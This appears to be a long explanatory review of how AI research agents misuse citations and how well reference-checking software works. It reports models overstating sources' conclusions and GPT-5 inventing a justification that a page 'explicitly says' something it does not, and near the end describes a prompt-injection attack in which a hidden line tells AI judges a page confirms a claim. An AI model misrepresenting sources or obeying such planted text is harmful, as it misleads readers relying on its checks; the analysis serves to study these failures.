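A language model judged each citation, scoring it 1 if the page supported the facts or was consistent with them, and 0 if the page contradicted them, did not mention them or left the judge uncertain. The figure of 48 percent for supported facts therefore doesn't mean that the other 52 percent were false. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but do not report how often they agreed with it, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

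For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps two pages of print. The paper mentions no such limit for the support test. If the same limit applied there, any claim supported only by text beyond that point would have counted as unsupported.

The samples look small. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but some of their reported success rates, such as 83.3, 93.3 and 96.7 percent, are impossible with 130 questions and fit a set of 30. In the experiment on search depth, Claude Opus 4.6 appears, from its percentages, to have had only about 40 to 50 citations at most settings, so its decline from 74 percent at 10 tool calls to 58 percent at 150 could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be easily explained by chance, but it could still come partly from the design if longer searches led to longer reports, with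 more uncited sentences for the software to attach to each link.

The actual support rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones, though nobody has measured by how much. The gap between models is harder to dismiss, because the same software and judge scored them all. The contrast between relevance and support is also harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 cited a page on the right topic 94 percent of the time, so a reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline will nearly always be reassured.

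### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A report can also mislead when every source it cites gives some support to its claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents, taken together, justify. In one example, a system wrote that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on unevenly distributed data. The documents it cited show that the technique reduces the problem, but that performance still falls as the data become more uneven.

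Their method has five steps:

1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
2. One agent searches all the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, while another looks for contrary evidence, limits and conditions.
3. The software works out which aspects of the conclusion the documents deal with, such as cost or accuracy.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
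5. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 or more meaning a material overstatement.

They tested seven systems, including some released in the second half of 2026. On the largest of their four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. The share of severe cases, which scored 4 or 5, was 2 to 6 percent for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and 35 percent for Gemini.

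Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. A system may combine findings that hold separately into a claim nobody has tested, for example that three ways of cutting a model's running costs will work together. It may omit the conditions under which a result holds. It may also use conclusive wording such as "definitively proves" where the evidence is still mixed. Questions that ask which of two approaches is more promising seem to encourage this, because the system has to pick one and then leaves out the evidence against it.

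Part of the reason is that the systems open few of the documents they cite. Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited and relied on search snippets for the rest, with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent of the documents it cited. A snippet often contains a paper's main finding but rarely its limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both models the full text of the cited documents and an instruction to match their claims to the evidence. Material overstatements fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less. So the models can keep a source's hedges when they have the full text and are told to match it, but when a user types an ordinary question, they have neither the text nor the instruction.

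The scores are uncertain, so the differences between systems are more convincing than the percentages. Two people rated 73 of the conclusions. They gave the same score to 58 percent and scores within one point of each other to 96 percent. The judge agreed with one of these raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but that rater gave 3 or higher to only 62 percent of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or higher. An agent whose job is to look for qualifications will also find some for almost any one-sentence conclusion.

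### Are people any better?

Comparing the failure rates in *Cited but Not Verified*, between 23 and 76 percent, with the 16.9 percent for human authors in medicine is unfair to the models. The medical raters tended to be lenient about loosely worded sentences, while Onweller and colleagues' automated judge failed a citation when in doubt. The human citations came from finished articles, most of them peer-reviewed, while the AI reports were unedited first drafts. At the shallowest search depth, the two models failed about 20 percent of the time, close to the human figure, but the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

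There is no figure for how often people invent references, although people did invent legal citations before chatbots. Liu and colleagues found a 2009 federal court order that discusses an invented citation, but they describe such cases as rare.

A fair comparison would need the same raters to judge human and AI citations on the same questions without knowing which was which. A study by Peters and Chin-Yee comes closer to this than most for dropped hedges. According to Singha Roy and colleagues, they tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly.

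## How well can software catch references to works that do not exist?

Software can quickly check whether a cited work exists, mostly by looking up titles and comparing strings. Several free checkers now do this, and some conferences run one on every submission. The better checkers catch most fabricated references, but they also flag some real ones. Since nearly all references are real, even an accurate checker can flag more real references than fabricated ones.

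### How a checker works

Most checkers follow roughly these steps. The similarity thresholds come from İlter's audit of AI survey papers.

1. Find the reference list and split each entry into title, authors, year, journal or conference, and identifiers.
2. Look up any DOI or arXiv number and fetch the title registered for it.
3. Compare that title with the cited one. Treat a similarity of 85 percent or more as a match, and anything below 50 percent as a different work.
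4. Compare the authors' surnames, allowing for "et al."
5. If the identifier is missing or does not settle the matter, search for the title in several registries and repeat the comparisons on the best result.
6. Return one of three answers: found, not found, or could not check. Use the last if a lookup failed or the entry had too little text to search.

*CheckIfExist* uses a common measure of title similarity. The measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title, and subtracts the result from 1. Turning "Daily Walking and Falls in Older Adults" into "Daily Cycling and Falls in Older Adults" takes 4 edits in 39 characters, so the similarity is 90 percent and a simple checker would accept the wrong study. İlter guards against this by also requiring every longer word in the cited title to have a close match in the record.

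Language models that check references sometimes call unclear ones hallucinated. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 271 references that the public record neither confirms nor contradicts, for example because an author appears as "Kate" instead of "Katherine". GPT-5.5 called 174 of them hallucinated, although it could have marked them as unclear.

### A real title with the wrong authors

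*Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education papers, includes a chimeric reference that would pass most of these steps. It credits a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. The conference and DOI are correct, but these three prominent researchers in the field did not write the paper. The DOI leads to a record with the cited title, so a program that does not compare authors will report the reference as found. Of the 30 hallucinated references in the audit, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors.

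Some checkers skip the author comparison. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) matches only titles, because reference lists often shorten names to initials or "et al.", so it would accept the Weintrop reference. Reviewers can run it offline on an ordinary laptop, in at most 35 seconds per paper, without uploading confidential manuscripts.

Comparing author names also causes false flags. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, found that Crossref sometimes returns a record with no authors. The published pseudocode for *CheckIfExist* marks an author as suspect if any one of three databases omits the name, so such a record would cause it to flag every author of a real paper.

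### How 17 percent became 0.14 percent

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any existing item. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures, İlter re-examined the data and in November replaced the figure with 0.14 percent, or 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references.

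Most of the original failures came from errors in extracting references from PDFs. When extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the original program looked up strings such as "10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps://doi.org/..." and recorded the identifier as hallucinated when the lookup failed. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were missing their endings.

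The program had flagged 939 citations. İlter traced 731 of them to references in the files used to typeset the papers, and an automated check confirmed 652 of those as the cited work. The other 208 flagged citations matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 turned out to be a fabrication. The program had extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

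For the new audit, İlter read the references directly from the source files. Even with clean text, the first automated pass was bad at finding fabrications. It flagged 49 references as suspect, either because it could not find the work or because the identifier belonged to a different work. Only 5 of the 49 were fabricated. The other 8 fabrications had titles that resembled real ones, so it classed them as partial matches, along with 269 references that were not fabricated.

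A second pass compared authors and flagged 67 references that resembled a real work by different people; 4 of these were fabrications. İlter had to review 326 references to find all 13 fabrications, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.14 percent. The first pass accepted 8,645 references because their titles matched, without comparing authors, and İlter did not review those again. It would have accepted a reference like the Weintrop one. If such references made up 17 in 30 of the fabrications, as they did in computing education, the rate would be about 0.3 percent, still far below 17 percent.

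PDF extraction also makes newer checkers less accurate, though the effect is much smaller. Li and colleagues ran their own checker, CiteTracer, on nearly the same set of sound references in two formats. It wrongly flagged 3.3 percent as hallucinated when reading structured files and 6.8 percent when reading PDFs.

### A common test

Developers have often released citation checkers without measuring their accuracy, or have measured it only on their own data. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a shared test of 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct. The rest contain 14 types of error, including DOIs that do not exist, real authors attached to an invented title, papers assigned to the wrong conference, and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. Most of the incorrect references are altered copies of real ones or were generated by a language model, but 108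 come from published papers.

Kim and colleagues compared 13 independent checkers. One only tested whether the DOI resolved, and the other 12 were language models that judged each reference from memory. The DOI test wrongly flagged the fewest real references, 4.3 percent, but caught only 22 percent of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged the most, 70.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, catching just over 90 percent of faulty references while wrongly flagging about 16 percent of real ones. Nearly all the models had trouble detecting swapped authors and slightly altered titles, which requires exact knowledge of the real reference.

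A model that works from memory also tends to treat an unfamiliar paper as fake. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41 percent on the main test to 76 percent on papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models, which had more recent training data, did about as well on the newer papers as on the main test. The test does not include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better, but a model working from memory cannot recognize a paper published after its training ended.

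The rates are also unstable. Changing the wording of the prompt moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on Opus 4.7 in September, its rate was 15.4 percent, up from 7.2 percent in May. The ranking of the models changed little with the wording, so it is more reliable than any one percentage.

### Why agents flag too much

Database access can help a model check papers it does not recognise, but it can also lead the model to flag more real references as fake. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 run up to five lookups per reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, its detection rate rose from 84 to 97 percent, and its false-positive rate rose from 41 to 48 percent. A similar setup with Sonnet 4.6 raised that model's false-positive rate from 13 to 43 percent.

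The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Every database lacks some real papers, so this rule wrongly flags more of them as databases are added. Suppose each of three databases lacks 15 percent of real papers and the gaps are unrelated. A given real paper then has a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.85³) of being missing from at least one database, but only a 0.3 percent chance (0.15³) of being missing from all three.

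Kim and colleagues therefore recommend flagging a work as missing only if every source lacks it, and having a person check the other unclear cases. A record that contradicts the reference would still justify a flag. This rule would help less than in my three-database example, because an obscure paper missing from one index is often missing from the others.

Their own system, a two-stage cascade, avoids most of the problem. First, a rule-based program called bibtex-updater sorts references into verified, hallucinated and uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can run as many as five lookups for each. The system flags any reference still unresolved after both stages. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, it caught 99.0 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the sound ones.

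Kim and colleagues describe this result as an upper bound. They developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so its checks partly match the errors in the test, and it may do worse on other kinds of fabrication. On a second, held-out set of references, the cascade's false-positive rate was 5.8 percent.

They left their own tool out of the ranking for this reason. Shi and colleagues and Li and colleagues were less cautious, and each ranked their own checker above its rivals. Results also depend heavily on the test. GPTZero's commercial checker wrongly flagged 17 percent of the sound references in Shi and colleagues' generated test set, 47 percent in their real-world set, and 37 percent in Li and colleagues' PDFs.

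### When fabrications are rare

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate of the 12 models in HALLMARK. It caught 47.6 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.0 percent of the sound ones. At those rates, in a collection of 100,000 references, 2 percent of them fabricated, it would catch 952 of the 2,000 fabrications and wrongly flag 4,900 of the 98,000 sound references. About 16 percent of the 5,852 flagged references would be fabricated.

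If only 0.14 percent were fabricated, as in İlter's survey papers, the model would catch about 67 of 140 fabrications and still wrongly flag almost 5,000 sound references. Its precision would then be about 1 percent. The same calculation gives these results for other checkers in the test:

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Precision if 2% are fabricated | Precision if 0.14% are fabricated |
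|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Two-stage cascade | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 3.6% |

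The 2 percent rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference looks high. Most of the audits of published papers and preprints described earlier put the rate below 0.4 percent, and only the SSRN estimate comes near 2 percent. The last column is therefore closer to what a checker would achieve on most collections.

### A month of arXiv submissions

The preprint server arXiv reported 40,363 submissions for September in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). The papers that Zhao and colleagues examined averaged about 44 references each. At that average, the September submissions contained about 1.78 million references. A checker with the cascade's false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would wrongly flag roughly 66,000 of them, or over 100,000 at the 5.8 percent rate from the held-out set.

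That month's references would include about 2,500 fabrications at İlter's rate, or 6,900 at the 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. Even at the higher rate, about nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

Running the software would cost very little. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their tool, RefChecker, to scan a whole conference's papers for about $0.04 each. At that price, checking the September submissions would cost about $1,600. Stringhini and Blackburn's tool, Hallucinator, handles 7.4 references per second and would finish the month's references in less than three days. Its speed depends mainly on the databases' query limits.

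Reviewing the flags would take much longer. At a minute each, 66,000 false flags would take 1,100 hours, which is full-time work for about seven people every month. A good interface could make this much faster, since Stringhini and Blackburn sorted 172 flags in what they call "a matter of minutes". But even at ten seconds per flag, the false ones alone would take more than 180 hours. Authors could check their own papers with much less work, because each would have fewer than two false flags on average and would usually know which works were real.

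Another option is to review only papers with several flags. If false flags were spread at random, about 920 of the 40,363 papers would have five or more, compared with roughly 33,000 with at least one. False flags would not really be random, though, because a hard-to-read PDF can produce a dozen. This approach would catch papers like the two that accounted for 11 of İlter's 13 fabrications, but it would miss papers with only one or two fabricated references.

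### What conferences found

ICLR, a large AI conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and screened them for fabricated references. According to ICLR (2026), its software extracted the references and checked them against several databases and a web search. The software had "a significant false positive rate" and would, for example, flag a real paper cited under an English translation of its title. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, reviewed the flags first, and the program chairs then rechecked all of them. At least three people looked at each flagged submission, and authors could appeal.

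Li and colleagues report that ICLR rejected 647 submissions, or 3.3 percent, for fabricated references. ICLR does not say how many flags its software raised, so the software's precision is unknown. CiteTracer later identified 98.6 percent of 807 fabricated references from the rejected papers. This result is weaker than it looks because the set includes only references that ICLR had already caught.

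An outside check by GPTZero had suggested a much higher rate. The company scanned 300 of the submissions and listed 50 (17 percent) as having a confirmed fabrication. Either those 300 were not typical or GPTZero's standard was looser than ICLR's. Fortune (2026), citing GPTZero's head, reported that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator as program chairs of two smaller conferences and found fabricated references in 8 of 408 submissions to one and 11 of 298 to the other. One of these references listed one of the chairs as an author and was so plausible that the chair had to check their own publication list to be sure it was not real.

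They also tested Hallucinator on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had already found fabrications. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and 107 of the flags were right. The 65 false flags had three main causes:

- In 32 cases, the software misread the PDF, for instance by running a journal's name into the title.
- In 23 cases, the author lists differed for a harmless reason. A citation of a book chapter may name the book's editor, for example, and one of a technical report may name the company.
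- In 10 cases, the work existed but was not in any of the databases.

Hallucinator's precision of 62 percent is far above anything in the HALLMARK table, but about 4 percent of the references in these papers were fabricated. It wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the sound references. At that rate, its precision would be at most about 5 percent in a collection where 0.14 percent of references were fabricated.

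### Which errors count?

Checkers disagree partly about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Li and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, use a strict rule that counts a reference as hallucinated even if only its year is off by one. Russinovich and colleagues count only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists. ICLR's standard covered nonexistent documents and "egregiously incorrect" details, which leaves a good deal to the reviewer's judgment.

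*Testing Our Foundations* shows how much the choice of definition matters. One reference it describes cites a real paper by Krueger, Huang, Liu, Santander, Weimer and Leach but omits Huang and Liu. The audit used categories adapted from Li and colleagues and classed 225 references with author errors of this general kind as hallucinations. When it applied a narrower rule to those 225 and to 239 others whose titles had no match, only 30 of the 464 met it.

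Different definitions explain only some of the discrepancies. Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or 1.1 percent. Russinovich and colleagues report that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers that year had at least two likely hallucinated references, even though they ignore errors in the year or conference. GPTZero probably missed some fabrications, since Hallucinator found 36 more in the 50 papers it checked. But some of the references that Russinovich and colleagues count as likely hallucinations may have been flagged by mistake.

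The definition can change which checker ranks first. Four of HALLMARK's error types involve real works cited with wrong details. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on these citations as false positives, bibtex-updater on its own did better than the cascade.

The narrower definition is fairer for deciding whether an author has cited an invented work, because people were already getting years and page numbers wrong before chatbots existed. A librarian correcting a database would want to know about these errors too. A checker can serve both uses by reporting which detail is wrong and showing the record that contradicts it, as CiteTracer does, instead of returning only "real" or "fake".

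## How well can software tell whether a source supports a claim?

Checking whether a source exists mostly means comparing strings. Checking whether it supports a claim is harder, because an accurate summary of a finding may share few words with the source and a false one may share nearly all of them. Most programs isolate the claim that the citation covers, obtain the source's full text, find the relevant passage, and then judge whether it supports, partly supports or contradicts the claim.

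### How each step can fail

Suppose the invented health article had a longer sentence: "Exercise classes are expensive, but a daily half-hour walk cut falls among people over 70 by a quarter (Harrow and Lind, 2019), so councils should build footpaths." Harrow and Lind report on page 208 that the walkers had a quarter fewer falls, but they add on page 210 that the difference may be partly because frail people dropped out of the walking group.

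1. The citation covers only the middle of the sentence. A program that tests the whole sentence will look for the cost of classes and the need for footpaths, find neither, and flag the citation for the wrong reason.
2. The journal may charge for access. The program may then get only the free first page, or the 2018 preprint, which reported a reduction of one third.
3. A search for walking, falls and people over 70 should find page 208. It can easily miss page 210, which repeats neither the age group nor the size of the effect.
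4. A program that has both pages must notice that the authors were cautious, while the article states flatly that walking cut falls. The article dropped a hedge, so the best verdict is "partly supported", though a lenient reader might accept the sentence.

If the program misses page 210 in the third step, it can't detect the dropped hedge in the fourth, however good its judgment is.

In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the search for evidence by having a model rewrite each citing sentence first. The model kept only the part the citation covers, restated it as something "the study" found, and joined separate claims with "and". They tested this on information science citations for which three experts had marked the relevant evidence in the sources. A model found 50 percent of that evidence when it searched with the original sentences and 64 percent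 when it searched with the rewritten ones.

All 18 programs that then judged the citations did better with this method than with the older ones. The quality of the evidence mattered much more than the wording of the claim. Even so, the best program scored only 0.69 on F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect checker and falls with missed cases or false alarms.

The method costs about 1.2 US cents per citation, mostly for reading the full text. A month of arXiv submissions contains an estimated 1.78 million references. Checking each one once with this method would cost about $21,000, compared with $1,600 for checking only whether the cited sources exist.

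### Finding the text and the passage

Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, tested each step of their RefVerifier software separately. The software obtained the full text of 571 of 992 references (57.6 percent). The rate was 86 percent in computer science but only 35 percent in biomedicine. Of the 421 missing texts, 231 (55 percent) were behind paywalls with no free copy anywhere, and 113 (27 percent) had a free copy that the software missed but a better version could find.

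Software finds the right passage much more easily in an abstract than in a full paper. For 98 percent of claims checked against abstracts, RefVerifier's top three passages included one that human annotators had marked, compared with only 68 percent of claims checked against full papers. Using abstracts alone would raise the score, but abstracts seldom include caveats like the one on page 210.

The full papers came from a medical test set described in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024). Five life-science students examined 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited articles and found errors in 39 percent. This is far above the usual rate for medical journals, but for about a third of the errors, the students couldn't tell what the article was cited for, often because several references shared one bracket.

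Sarol and colleagues then tested software on the same citations. Their search program missed almost half of the evidence sentences even when it could return 20 per citation. GPT-4, which they tested in February 2024, approved nearly every citation. It recognised 90 percent of the accurate ones but very few of the inaccurate ones, for which its F1 score was 0.09.

Newer models do better. Mocan and colleagues gave 100 of these medical citations to GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 OpenAI model. It judged up to 73 correctly when given the annotators' passages, and up to 64 when given passages the software had found. Since RefVerifier obtains only 35 percent of biomedical sources, it would probably judge fewer than one in four medical citations correctly.

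Those scores count "partially supported" as "supported". When Mocan and colleagues counted it as "not enough information", accuracy on the medical test fell from 72 to 32 percent. A claim that omits its source's hedge is only partially supported, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well a checker detects dropped hedges.

### Eight real manuscripts

In an end-to-end test, RefVerifier checked 145 citations in eight scientific manuscripts, and 71 percent of its verdicts matched a human annotator's. The most common mismatch, in 25 cases, was a verdict of "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". Counting those as matches would raise the figure to about 90 percent.

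Most of the claims in these manuscripts were well supported, so neither figure shows how well RefVerifier catches errors. A program that answered "supported" every time might have scored about as well. Only one person did the annotation, so we also don't know how often a second annotator would have agreed.

RefVerifier's speed is more impressive. It took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, most of it spent downloading sources. A person spending ten minutes on each claim would need about ten hours to check the 60 or so in a typical manuscript.

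Eleven experienced reviewers tried the software and gave it a median usefulness rating of 6 out of 7. They complained that it often answered "partially supported" over small differences in terminology. For some paywalled papers, it retrieved only the free first pages and answered "not supported" instead of warning that it couldn't read the full source.

### The Princeton test of legal citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built LePhantomCite, a test made up of 1,300 short passages, at Princeton. One thousand passages come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers put errors into half of those passages. The other 300 are one-sentence case summaries that language models wrote from memory, which the researchers checked against Westlaw. Overall, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain one of five kinds of error.

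The researchers gave GPT-5 search tools and up to 30 steps per passage. In a blog post, Liu and her co-authors reported that it caught 18.2 percent of wrong pinpoint citations, and they blamed free databases, which often lack official page numbers. The paper's newer figure is 52.8 percent. The table also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model:

| Share of errors caught | GPT-5, blog post | GPT-5, paper | Claude Code, paper |
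|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name belongs to another case | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The figure for misrepresented content may make software look better at catching lawyers' errors than it is. More than half of the misrepresentations come from summaries that models wrote from memory. A model that guesses what a case decided may get even the subject wrong, whereas a lawyer's overstatement is usually subtler.

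GPT-5 also raised about 400 false alarms in the 390 test passages, for a precision of 40.8 percent. Claude Code missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, about one for every six passages, for a precision of 76.1 percent. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Real briefs presumably contain far fewer errors, so precision would be lower there.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database CourtListener. The test included 132 sound citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them, GPT-5 25.0 percent and Claude Code 10.9 percent. The better agents searched elsewhere before deciding. GPT-5, for example, confirmed one unpublished decision by finding another court's opinion that cited it.

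GPT-5 also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs. In one, the lawyers quoted the Supreme Court as writing "so theoretical and broad", but the actual words were "so abstract and sweeping".

### Wrong pages that the model could read

Missing page numbers explain part of GPT-5's trouble with pinpoint citations, since about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. But models also have trouble with pinpoint citations when they are given the text of the cited page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations, changed either the case or just the page number, and gave the models the text of the page now cited. The 14 model configurations caught at least 93 percent of citations switched to an unrelated case. When only the page had changed, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent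 in briefs.

In one example, a court had cited page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, which it does not. A lawyer who read only this explanation would probably believe it. About two-thirds of the missed errors Verma examined came with a similar invented justification.

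Verma then told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. The results for court opinions show how much this depends on the model:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter instructions | Sound citations flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
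| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more likely to flag errors but no better at telling real errors from false alarms. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash but too pessimistic for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more errors while its false alarms rose by only one point.

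A wrong page in the right case is also a fairly mild error, since the reader can usually find the passage a few pages away. Some of the changed pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in 84 to 88 percent of their judgments. The result is worrying because the models failed by accepting a page on the right topic without finding the claim in it.

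### Newer models and larger tests

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations, mostly about machine learning. The models were given the relevant passage from each source, so the test covers only the last of the four steps. They had to label each citation as correct or choose one of nine kinds of error. The researchers had introduced most of the errors deliberately.

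The models were very good at recognising a source that had nothing to do with the claim, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.99. Such citations do appear in real papers, including an article on organic materials in electronics that cites a study of moth pheromones. The models did much worse at identifying claims broader than the evidence (0.28 to 0.53) and claims that the source supports only in part (0.19 to 0.43). Some of these errors may be cases where a model noticed a problem but chose the wrong label, rather than approving the citation.

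Liu, Zhou and colleagues also report scores of 0.92 to 0.97 for simply separating correct from incorrect citations, but these look too high. Each score is the average of a model's scores on the two groups, and elsewhere in the paper no model scores above 0.86 on correct citations. Even with a perfect score on incorrect citations, a model could therefore average no more than 0.93, yet seven of the eight models are above that. The lower scores elsewhere in the paper would mean that the models got roughly 80 to 90 percent of citations right.

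The subtler errors are hard to detect because a source can match a claim's topic and vocabulary without supporting it, as a real case in the same paper shows. One study used three focus groups and cited a review of published studies as recommending that number. The review had only counted how many groups other researchers used, and its authors later wrote that they had never recommended a number.

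*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) contains a larger legal test of 3,396 claims. The cited decision refutes half of them, supports a quarter and doesn't address the rest. Some claims in the last group include plausible details that aren't in the decision, such as the length of a prison sentence, which makes them useful for testing whether a model will report that it found nothing.

### Whose verdict is right?

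All these scores depend on human judgments, and people disagree about whether a source supports a claim. The students in the study by Sarol and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.31 on whether citations were accurate. The experts who worked with He, Wu and colleagues reached 0.75, close to the average of 0.73 that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. A checker should therefore aim to agree with an expert as often as a second expert does, because nobody can measure better performance than that. The fairest tests would concentrate on serious errors, where people agree more.

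Automatic checkers disagree with each other too. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 percent to about 18 percent. When they compared three of the checkers more closely, 60 to 80 percent of the citations that one flagged were accepted by another. In an earlier test against human labels, the strictest checker had accepted only a quarter of the supported claims, so many of its flags were probably false alarms. The measured failure rates of deep research agents depend just as much on the choice of judge.

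Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect checker without trusting its verdicts. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the checker scores how well each source supports its claim. The threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them its score is no higher than the threshold. Flagging every citation that scores at or below the threshold will therefore catch at least 90 percent of such unsupported citations on average. The guarantee holds even if the checker is poor, but people will then have to review many more sound citations.

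The guarantee covers only errors of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold using irrelevant passages, which are easy to reject, the software caught only 37 percent of the harder errors that people had labelled in another test. An organisation that wants the guarantee has to collect examples of the errors its own systems make and keep those examples up to date.

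### Biased judges and hidden instructions

Research that Goo and colleagues review has found that models that grade text tend to prefer their own writing, react to irrelevant features such as length, and sometimes change their verdict when asked again. A grading model may also share the mistakes of the model it is checking. If both learned the same false statement in training, the grading model may read it into a source that doesn't contain it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that models tended to silently correct wrong names and technical terms before judging, and so overlooked the errors.

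The owner of a cited website could also try to influence the verdict by adding a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI system that the page confirms the claim. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions aimed at the model reading it. It could work because a model reads a page as one stream of text. The tests described here used ordinary documents, so their scores don't show how often such an attack would succeed. Goo and colleagues leave hostile inputs to future work.

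### Second opinions, quotations and abstaining

One way to address bias in AI judges is to use a checker from a different company. The citation module in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out a paper's most important claims and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare them with the cited sources. It also instructs Gemini to use only the attached source, to limit the influence of what the model learned in training.

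A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checkers that each miss 40 percent of errors will together miss 16 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40 percent if they miss the same ones. Verma found that models from three companies had trouble with the same kind of error, so the real combined miss rate is probably well above 16 percent. Flagging every citation that either checker rejects also combines their false alarms.

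Requiring an exact quotation is a better safeguard. The checker has to copy out the passage that supports the claim, and ordinary software then confirms that those words are in the source. This would have exposed GPT-5's invented sentence about context. Software can also search the source for words that the author put in quotation marks. In 92 percent of the errors involving quotations that GPT-5 missed in Verma's test, the quoted words were nowhere on the page, so a simple text search would have caught nearly all of those.

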